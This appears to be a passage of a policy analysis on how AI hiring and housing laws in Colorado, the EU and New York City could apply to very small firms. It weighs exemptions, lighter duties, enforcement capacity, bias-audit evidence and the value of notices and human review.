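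EU law is stricter on paper. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) explain in *Global AI Governance Overview* that the AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from having to document them for companies that build on them, unless the model poses systemic risk. But a firm that sets up such a model to rank job applicants would probably be the provider of a high-risk system, because the Act also covers systems that a firm puts into service for its own use. The firm would then owe all the Article 16 duties, even without documentation from the original developer.

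Few 12-person firms are likely to run an open-weight model for hiring themselves, because that takes some technical skill. They are more likely to buy a cheap hiring tool from a company that runs the tool on such a model. Because that company sells the tool for hiring, it is a developer in Colorado and a provider in the EU, and the ordinary duties apply to it.

### What the developer cannot see

Even with a purpose-built tool, the harm depends on settings the customer chooses. Suppose a tool's scores follow a bell curve in two groups of applicants, with the same spread, but group B's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. If one employer sets a passing score that 80% of group A meet, about 71% of group B meet it. If another sets a higher passing score that only 20% of group A meet, about 13% of group B do.

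American regulators have long used a rough test for bias in hiring: one group's pass rate should be at least four-fifths of the other's. The first employer meets the test with a ratio of 0.88 and the second fails it with 0.63, although both use the same tool with the same scores. The developer could test a range of cutoffs and warn its customers about the high ones, but it would need to know each customer's cutoff to tell which ones were causing harm.

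The developer also can't see how a letting agent treats a "medium risk" rating, or why a tenant withheld rent. It could require customers to report these things, as SafeRent now does with vouchers, but it would then depend on the same small firms that the law exempts.

Developers could take over some of the notices. People applying through Workday create an account on its platform before they apply, so Workday could tell them at that point that software may rank them. But a developer whose tool works behind the scenes has no contact with applicants. And a notice on a platform can't explain an employer's later decision to reject someone.

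| Risk | How far developer duties can cover it |
|---|---|
| Bias built into a tool sold for these decisions | Most of it, if the law requires testing and the developer has data on the groups |
| The same mistake at many firms | Well, because one correction reaches every customer |
| Wrong or incomplete records | Fairly well, if someone tells the applicant which company supplied them |
| High bars and careless review | Barely, beyond instructions and warnings |
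| Applicants who never learn about the tool | Only where the developer runs the application form |
| General chatbots used against their terms | Hardly at all under Colorado's act |
| Models that a firm runs itself | Hardly at all |

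## Can every deployer be given lighter duties instead of an exemption?

Lawmakers can give every deployer a few light duties. This looks better than an exemption when the duties are notice and human review, because a firm that makes decisions about few people has few people to notify and few decisions to review. Impact assessments and bias tests have high fixed costs, so they make more sense for firms that make many decisions. But writing a law that covers every firm is much easier than getting every firm to comply. New York City's hiring law has no size threshold, and researchers looking for the bias audits it requires found them at about one in 20 employers.

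### What lighter rules would ask of a 12-person firm

The plumbing firm in Denver has 12 staff and ranks 80 CVs to fill one job. A letting agency of the same size uses a screening tool on 2,000 applicants a year for 100 flats.

The simplest rule would require both firms to tell applicants about the tool, explain refusals and offer a human review. Suppose each firm spends five hours a year adapting and updating a template, one in 20 refused applicants asks for a review, and each review takes half an hour. The plumbing firm would spend about 7 hours a year and the letting agency about 53. These inputs are guesses, but most of the work rises with the number of people refused, so the plumbing firm would have little to do even without a threshold.

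The plumbing firm would probably find it easier to make time for a review than to find an independent reviewer. The Colorado General Assembly requires the reviewer to be trained and to have the authority to change the decision, but it doesn't require a different person from the one who made it, so the owner could review their own refusal. That may still help the applicant in 40th place, whose CV the owner may never have read.

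Lawmakers could add heavier duties for firms that make more than a certain number of decisions. If firms that made 1,000 or more a year had to write an impact assessment, the letting agency would have to write one and the plumbing firm would not, although a headcount threshold would treat them alike. A trigger based on the kind of decision, like the EU's rule for credit and insurance, does less to separate them, because hiring and housing both matter a great deal to applicants and a list of serious decisions would probably include both.

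The exemption could also be conditional, letting a firm skip the assessment as long as it used an independently tested tool for its intended purpose. The letting agency might qualify, but the plumbing firm would not, because nobody tested its general chatbot for ranking CVs. The prospect of qualifying might persuade the owner to buy a proper hiring tool.

The test behind this exemption may not match how the firm uses the tool. New York City's rules, for example, judge a scoring tool by the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever passing score an employer sets. Suppose groups A and B are equally large and have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, but group B's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. Group B's pass rate is 0.82 times group A's at the overall median, which meets the four-fifths test, but 0.69 times group A's at a passing score that only 20%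 of group A reach. The exemption should therefore apply only to tested settings. The exemption would also encourage small firms to buy the same few approved tools, which makes correlated error more likely.

Templates and official help leave the duties alone and reduce the work, so lawmakers can combine them with any of the other rules.

| Rule | Plumbing firm, 80 applicants | Letting agency, 2,000 applicants |
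|---|---|---|
| Notice and human review for all | About 7 hours a year | About 53 hours a year |
| Impact assessment from 1,000 decisions a year | No assessment | Assessment |
| Impact assessment for hiring and housing | Assessment | Assessment |
| No assessment if the firm uses a tested tool as intended | Assessment, unless it replaces the chatbot | No assessment while it meets the condition |
| Templates and official help | Same duties, less work | Same duties, less work |

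### Security rules for health records and card payments

Two American systems cover very small firms but adjust their requirements. The HIPAA Security Rule, which protects electronic health records, applies to a dentist working alone as well as to a hospital chain. When a practice chooses its security measures, it may consider its size, its technical systems, the cost of the measures and the risk to patients' data.

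Some measures are compulsory for everyone, including an analysis of the risks to the data. Others are "addressable", which means a practice must adopt them if they are reasonable and appropriate there. If a measure is not, the practice has to write down why and use an equivalent one where that would be reasonable. A dentist might explain why one small office doesn't need the same access control system as a hospital.

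This flexibility has not produced good compliance. When the Department of Health and Human Services audited health-care organisations in 2016 and 2017, only 14% substantially met the duty to analyse their risks, which is compulsory for organisations of every size. The department later proposed making nearly all the addressable measures compulsory, partly because some organisations had treated them as optional. Colorado's provision for human review where "commercially reasonable" could fail in the same way unless the final rules set a minimum for every firm.

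Card companies instead require every shop that accepts cards to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, but vary the proof it must give by how many card payments it takes. Visa requires a detailed yearly report, usually from an outside assessor, from merchants with more than 6 million Visa transactions a year. The smallest merchants normally fill in a self-assessment questionnaire, which is much shorter for an online shop that leaves all its card data to an approved supplier than for one that stores card numbers. This shorter questionnaire is similar to the conditional exemption for tested AI tools. A merchant that suffers a breach can lose its lighter treatment.

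The system is easy to run because the shop's bank already counts the transactions. A developer that hosts a screening tool could likewise count the people it scores for each customer and tell that customer which duties apply.

Banks also enforce the card standard through their contracts with merchants, but here the comparison with AI developers is weaker. A bank may have to pay if a merchant leaks card numbers, so it has a financial reason to check. A developer usually loses nothing when a landlord refuses someone without a proper review, and it may lose the customer if it complains. Lawmakers who want small deployers policed by developers would have to give developers a reason to do it.

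### One part-time post in Colorado

Colorado's legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 and 0.4 of a post for 2026–27 to deal with deployers of every size. The estimate was $100,403 and 0.8 of a post before the department supplied new information, according to the Colorado Joint Budget Committee's *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026).

Nobody knows how many deployers this post would oversee, so this rough estimate assumes that Colorado has 150,000 firms with employees. The 5% of American firms that expected to use AI in human resources include some that would not use it to judge anyone, but leave out landlords and lenders that use it to judge their customers. The table therefore uses 1%, 5% and 10% as possible shares of firms that use AI in consequential decisions. A full-time employee works about 2,080 hours a year, so 0.4 of a post is 832 hours. If reviewing one deployer takes ten hours,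 the post can complete 83 reviews a year.

| Share of firms | Deployers | Time per deployer each year | Years to review each one once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,500 | 33 minutes | 18 |
| 5% | 7,500 | 7 minutes | 90 |
| 10% | 15,000 | 3 minutes | 180 |

The department could do better than this, because the money pays for staff in addition to the consumer protection lawyers it already has. It could also do worse, because the act starts halfway through the budget year, the department has to write the rules, and the estimate leaves out landlords with no employees. The department would have needed 45 years to cover 7,500 deployers even with the original 0.8 of a post.

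Safety inspections reduced injuries without reaching every firm, partly because firms faced a real chance of a visit and a fine. A small deployer that can expect one review in 90 years has little to fear unless an applicant complains, so the system depends on applicants knowing that they can complain. An easy improvement would be to put the attorney general's complaint address in every refusal notice.

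Outsiders may also find it hard to learn whether the law is working. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many actions the state filed against deployers and how many chances to fix a violation it offered. The act does not require a breakdown by firm size. The subsection that requires the reports also expires on 1 January 2030, so it seems to guarantee only two.

### New York City's hiring law

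New York City has the longest record of applying an AI law to employers of every size. Its Local Law 144 requires bias audits and notices. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

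These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer doesn't have to publish an audit if it doesn't use such a tool, or if the tool has too little influence to count. Under the city's rules, a score counts only if it is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrules another conclusion. Employers judge this for themselves, so two firms can use the same product and reach different answers. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some employers may also have sent notices directly to applicants, which the students could not see because they did not apply for the jobs.

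Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer had to publish one. The city could end the ambiguity by making every employer state whether it uses a covered tool. A statement takes a minute to write, but thousands of firms that don't use AI for hiring would have to write one too.

The study provides very little evidence about small firms, because most of its sample came from employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates and from the country's top 100 internship providers, which tend to be large or professional employers. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), provides more evidence about large firms. The team spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits published by November 2024, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Many of the other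 Fortune 500 companies may have no covered tool or may not hire in New York. Still, these companies have lawyers and money, so a lack of resources can't be the main reason audits are so rare.

Weak enforcement is a more likely reason. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible agency. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* notes that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Few complaints from the public would get through such a system, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence of how many employers comply.

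The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. All of these companies had already published an audit, so neither review covered the employers that had published nothing. The agency's reply that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance is therefore not very reassuring.

The agency agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints, but cited limited resources and declined to look for violations that nobody had reported. Timko and Schmidt write that the law allows the agency to look for them, while Wright and colleagues believe it does not. Colorado should settle in advance whether its own enforcer has this power, since the enforcer will also be tempted to wait for complaints.

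### Do small firms know the rules?

Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of small deployers whether they know their duties under AI law. The available evidence comes from people who sell to them or advise them.

Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) held 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups for *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*. The AI Act's duty to train staff had applied since February 2025, but one developer told them that many customers had done nothing about it and did not consider it mandatory. Another developer, by contrast, said customers were so afraid of the deployer duties in Article 26 that they hesitated to buy. A firm with only second-hand knowledge of a law could easily make either mistake.

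A consultant writing for IAPP assessed the readiness of about a dozen organisations. Many had read the developer's long list of duties and concluded that compliance was "the vendor's job". When he asked which AI systems they used, they named three or four, and then someone from human resources would mention a screening tool on trial. These organisations had hired a consultant, so the typical letting agency probably knows less. However, he earns money from such gaps and may overstate them.

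Official help can leave small firms confused too. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a publicly funded German guide for smaller companies, explains clearly that most everyday uses of AI carry few duties. For high-risk systems, it lists technical documentation, risk management and registration, but doesn't explain that developers are responsible for most of this work or mention that deployers have to keep logs. A recruitment agency that relied on this guide might prepare documents it isn't required to produce and delete logs it has to keep.

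### Fewer duties and more help in the EU

Hacker and colleagues oppose a general exemption for small firms because a biased hiring tool does the same harm whatever the size of the company behind it. They would instead cut duplicate duties for deployers of every size and give smaller firms more help. They wrote their study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, with support from the German AI Association.

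Among the deployer duties, they mainly want to drop the separate duty to monitor because, they argue, European liability law already expects anyone who uses a potentially harmful product to watch it and stop using it if it becomes dangerous. They would keep the duty to warn developers and authorities.

For a rejected tenant, liability law is a poor substitute for a monitoring duty, because she has to discover the harm and sue, and the researchers accept that no public body enforces it. But a firm with 200 applicants a year could rarely detect a moderate bias however carefully it monitored its tool. Dropping the monitoring duty for small deployers would therefore lose little if they still kept their logs and reported obvious faults. Dropping it for a large bank would lose much more, because the bank has enough cases to find a bias. The EU did not adopt this proposal when it amended the Act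 in 2026.

The study also criticises the fundamental rights impact assessment, which among ordinary private firms applies only to certain lenders and insurers. Hiring carries similar risks of discrimination, so the study proposes requiring the assessment from all private deployers of high-risk systems or from none. Consistency is a reasonable aim, but the first option would cover a 12-person firm that hires once a year, and the second would exempt a bank with a million borrowers. A threshold based on the number of decisions would avoid both results.

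The proposals for practical help are easier to support. They include free consultations, shared tools for testing bias, vouchers for training, and guides for common uses. A recruitment guide, for example, would list the documents a small employer needs and supply templates. Germany opened an AI service desk in July 2025, the European Commission has one too, and Spain's AI agency published 16 practical guides in December 2025. There is no evidence yet on whether this help makes small deployers comply.

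### Does notice prevent anything?

Consumer and civil-rights groups object that telling people about a tool does little to protect them. Consumer Reports, which worked on the study of 391 employers, concludes in *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits. The students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average and often found nothing, and none of the audit reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

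This is strong evidence against notices that a firm merely posts. Colorado lets firms post the notice they give before a decision, but it has to be close to where the applicant deals with the firm. The explanation after a refusal is more promising because it has to include instructions for requesting a review.

Even then, the protection depends on how often people request a review. If ten landlords with the same tool all wrongly refuse a tenant, and their reviewers each catch half of such mistakes, reviewing all ten refusals will almost certainly correct at least one. If she has only a 5% chance of requesting a review from each landlord, her chance of getting any refusal corrected is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. If she has a 50% chance of requesting each review, it is about 94%. The groups are therefore right that notice is not enough, but a notice that makes it easy to request a review could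 get many wrongful refusals corrected. Firms with many applicants could also review a random sample of refusals without waiting for requests.

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, recommend a central register of audits in a standard format. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared. If developers filed the audits of the tools they sell, a 12-person firm would only have to name the tool it uses.

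### Do light duties add up?

Business groups object that a duty may look light in one law but become heavy when a firm has to follow several. Detailed rules can add to the burden. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), Colorado's August draft proposes detailed standards for refusal notices and human review. The law firm Seyfarth argues in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) that the draft creates more work than a reader of the statutes would expect. Law firms have a commercial interest in making rules sound demanding. A small firm may also need the detail, even if it dislikes it, because it can't work out what to do from the phrase "meaningful human review" alone.

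Some duties add up more than others when a firm operates in several places. Suppose a recruitment agency with 12 staff uses one ranking tool for jobs in Denver, Chicago and New York. It could probably write one notice that satisfies all three places and send it early enough to meet the strictest deadline. It could also make the explanation and review that Colorado requires its normal practice everywhere. But only New York requires a yearly bias audit, which the agency may have to pay for. Differing audit requirements are therefore a better argument for exempting small firms than repeated notices, which are a weak one.

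Lawmakers can also let one document meet several duties. Colorado already lets creditors satisfy the state's act with a notice under federal credit law, if the notice also contains the information the act requires. The act has no matching provision for landlords, although they must send a similar federal notice when they refuse someone because of a screening report. FPF, a privacy think tank, has urged Colorado to make its rules fit existing state and federal privacy law. Ogletree (2026), another law firm, reports that the attorney general also asked how to divide the work when a deployer relies on a supplier's tool. Letting the supplier prepare the notice would save a small firm more time than shortening the notice would.

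Keeping up with changes in the law is harder to share out. Colorado replaced its first act before it took effect, then published draft rules for the new act less than five months before that act was due to start. A firm with 12 staff has nobody to follow these changes, however light the final duties are. Fixed start dates and a single official page with the current forms would help such a firm without weakening protections for the people it turns down.
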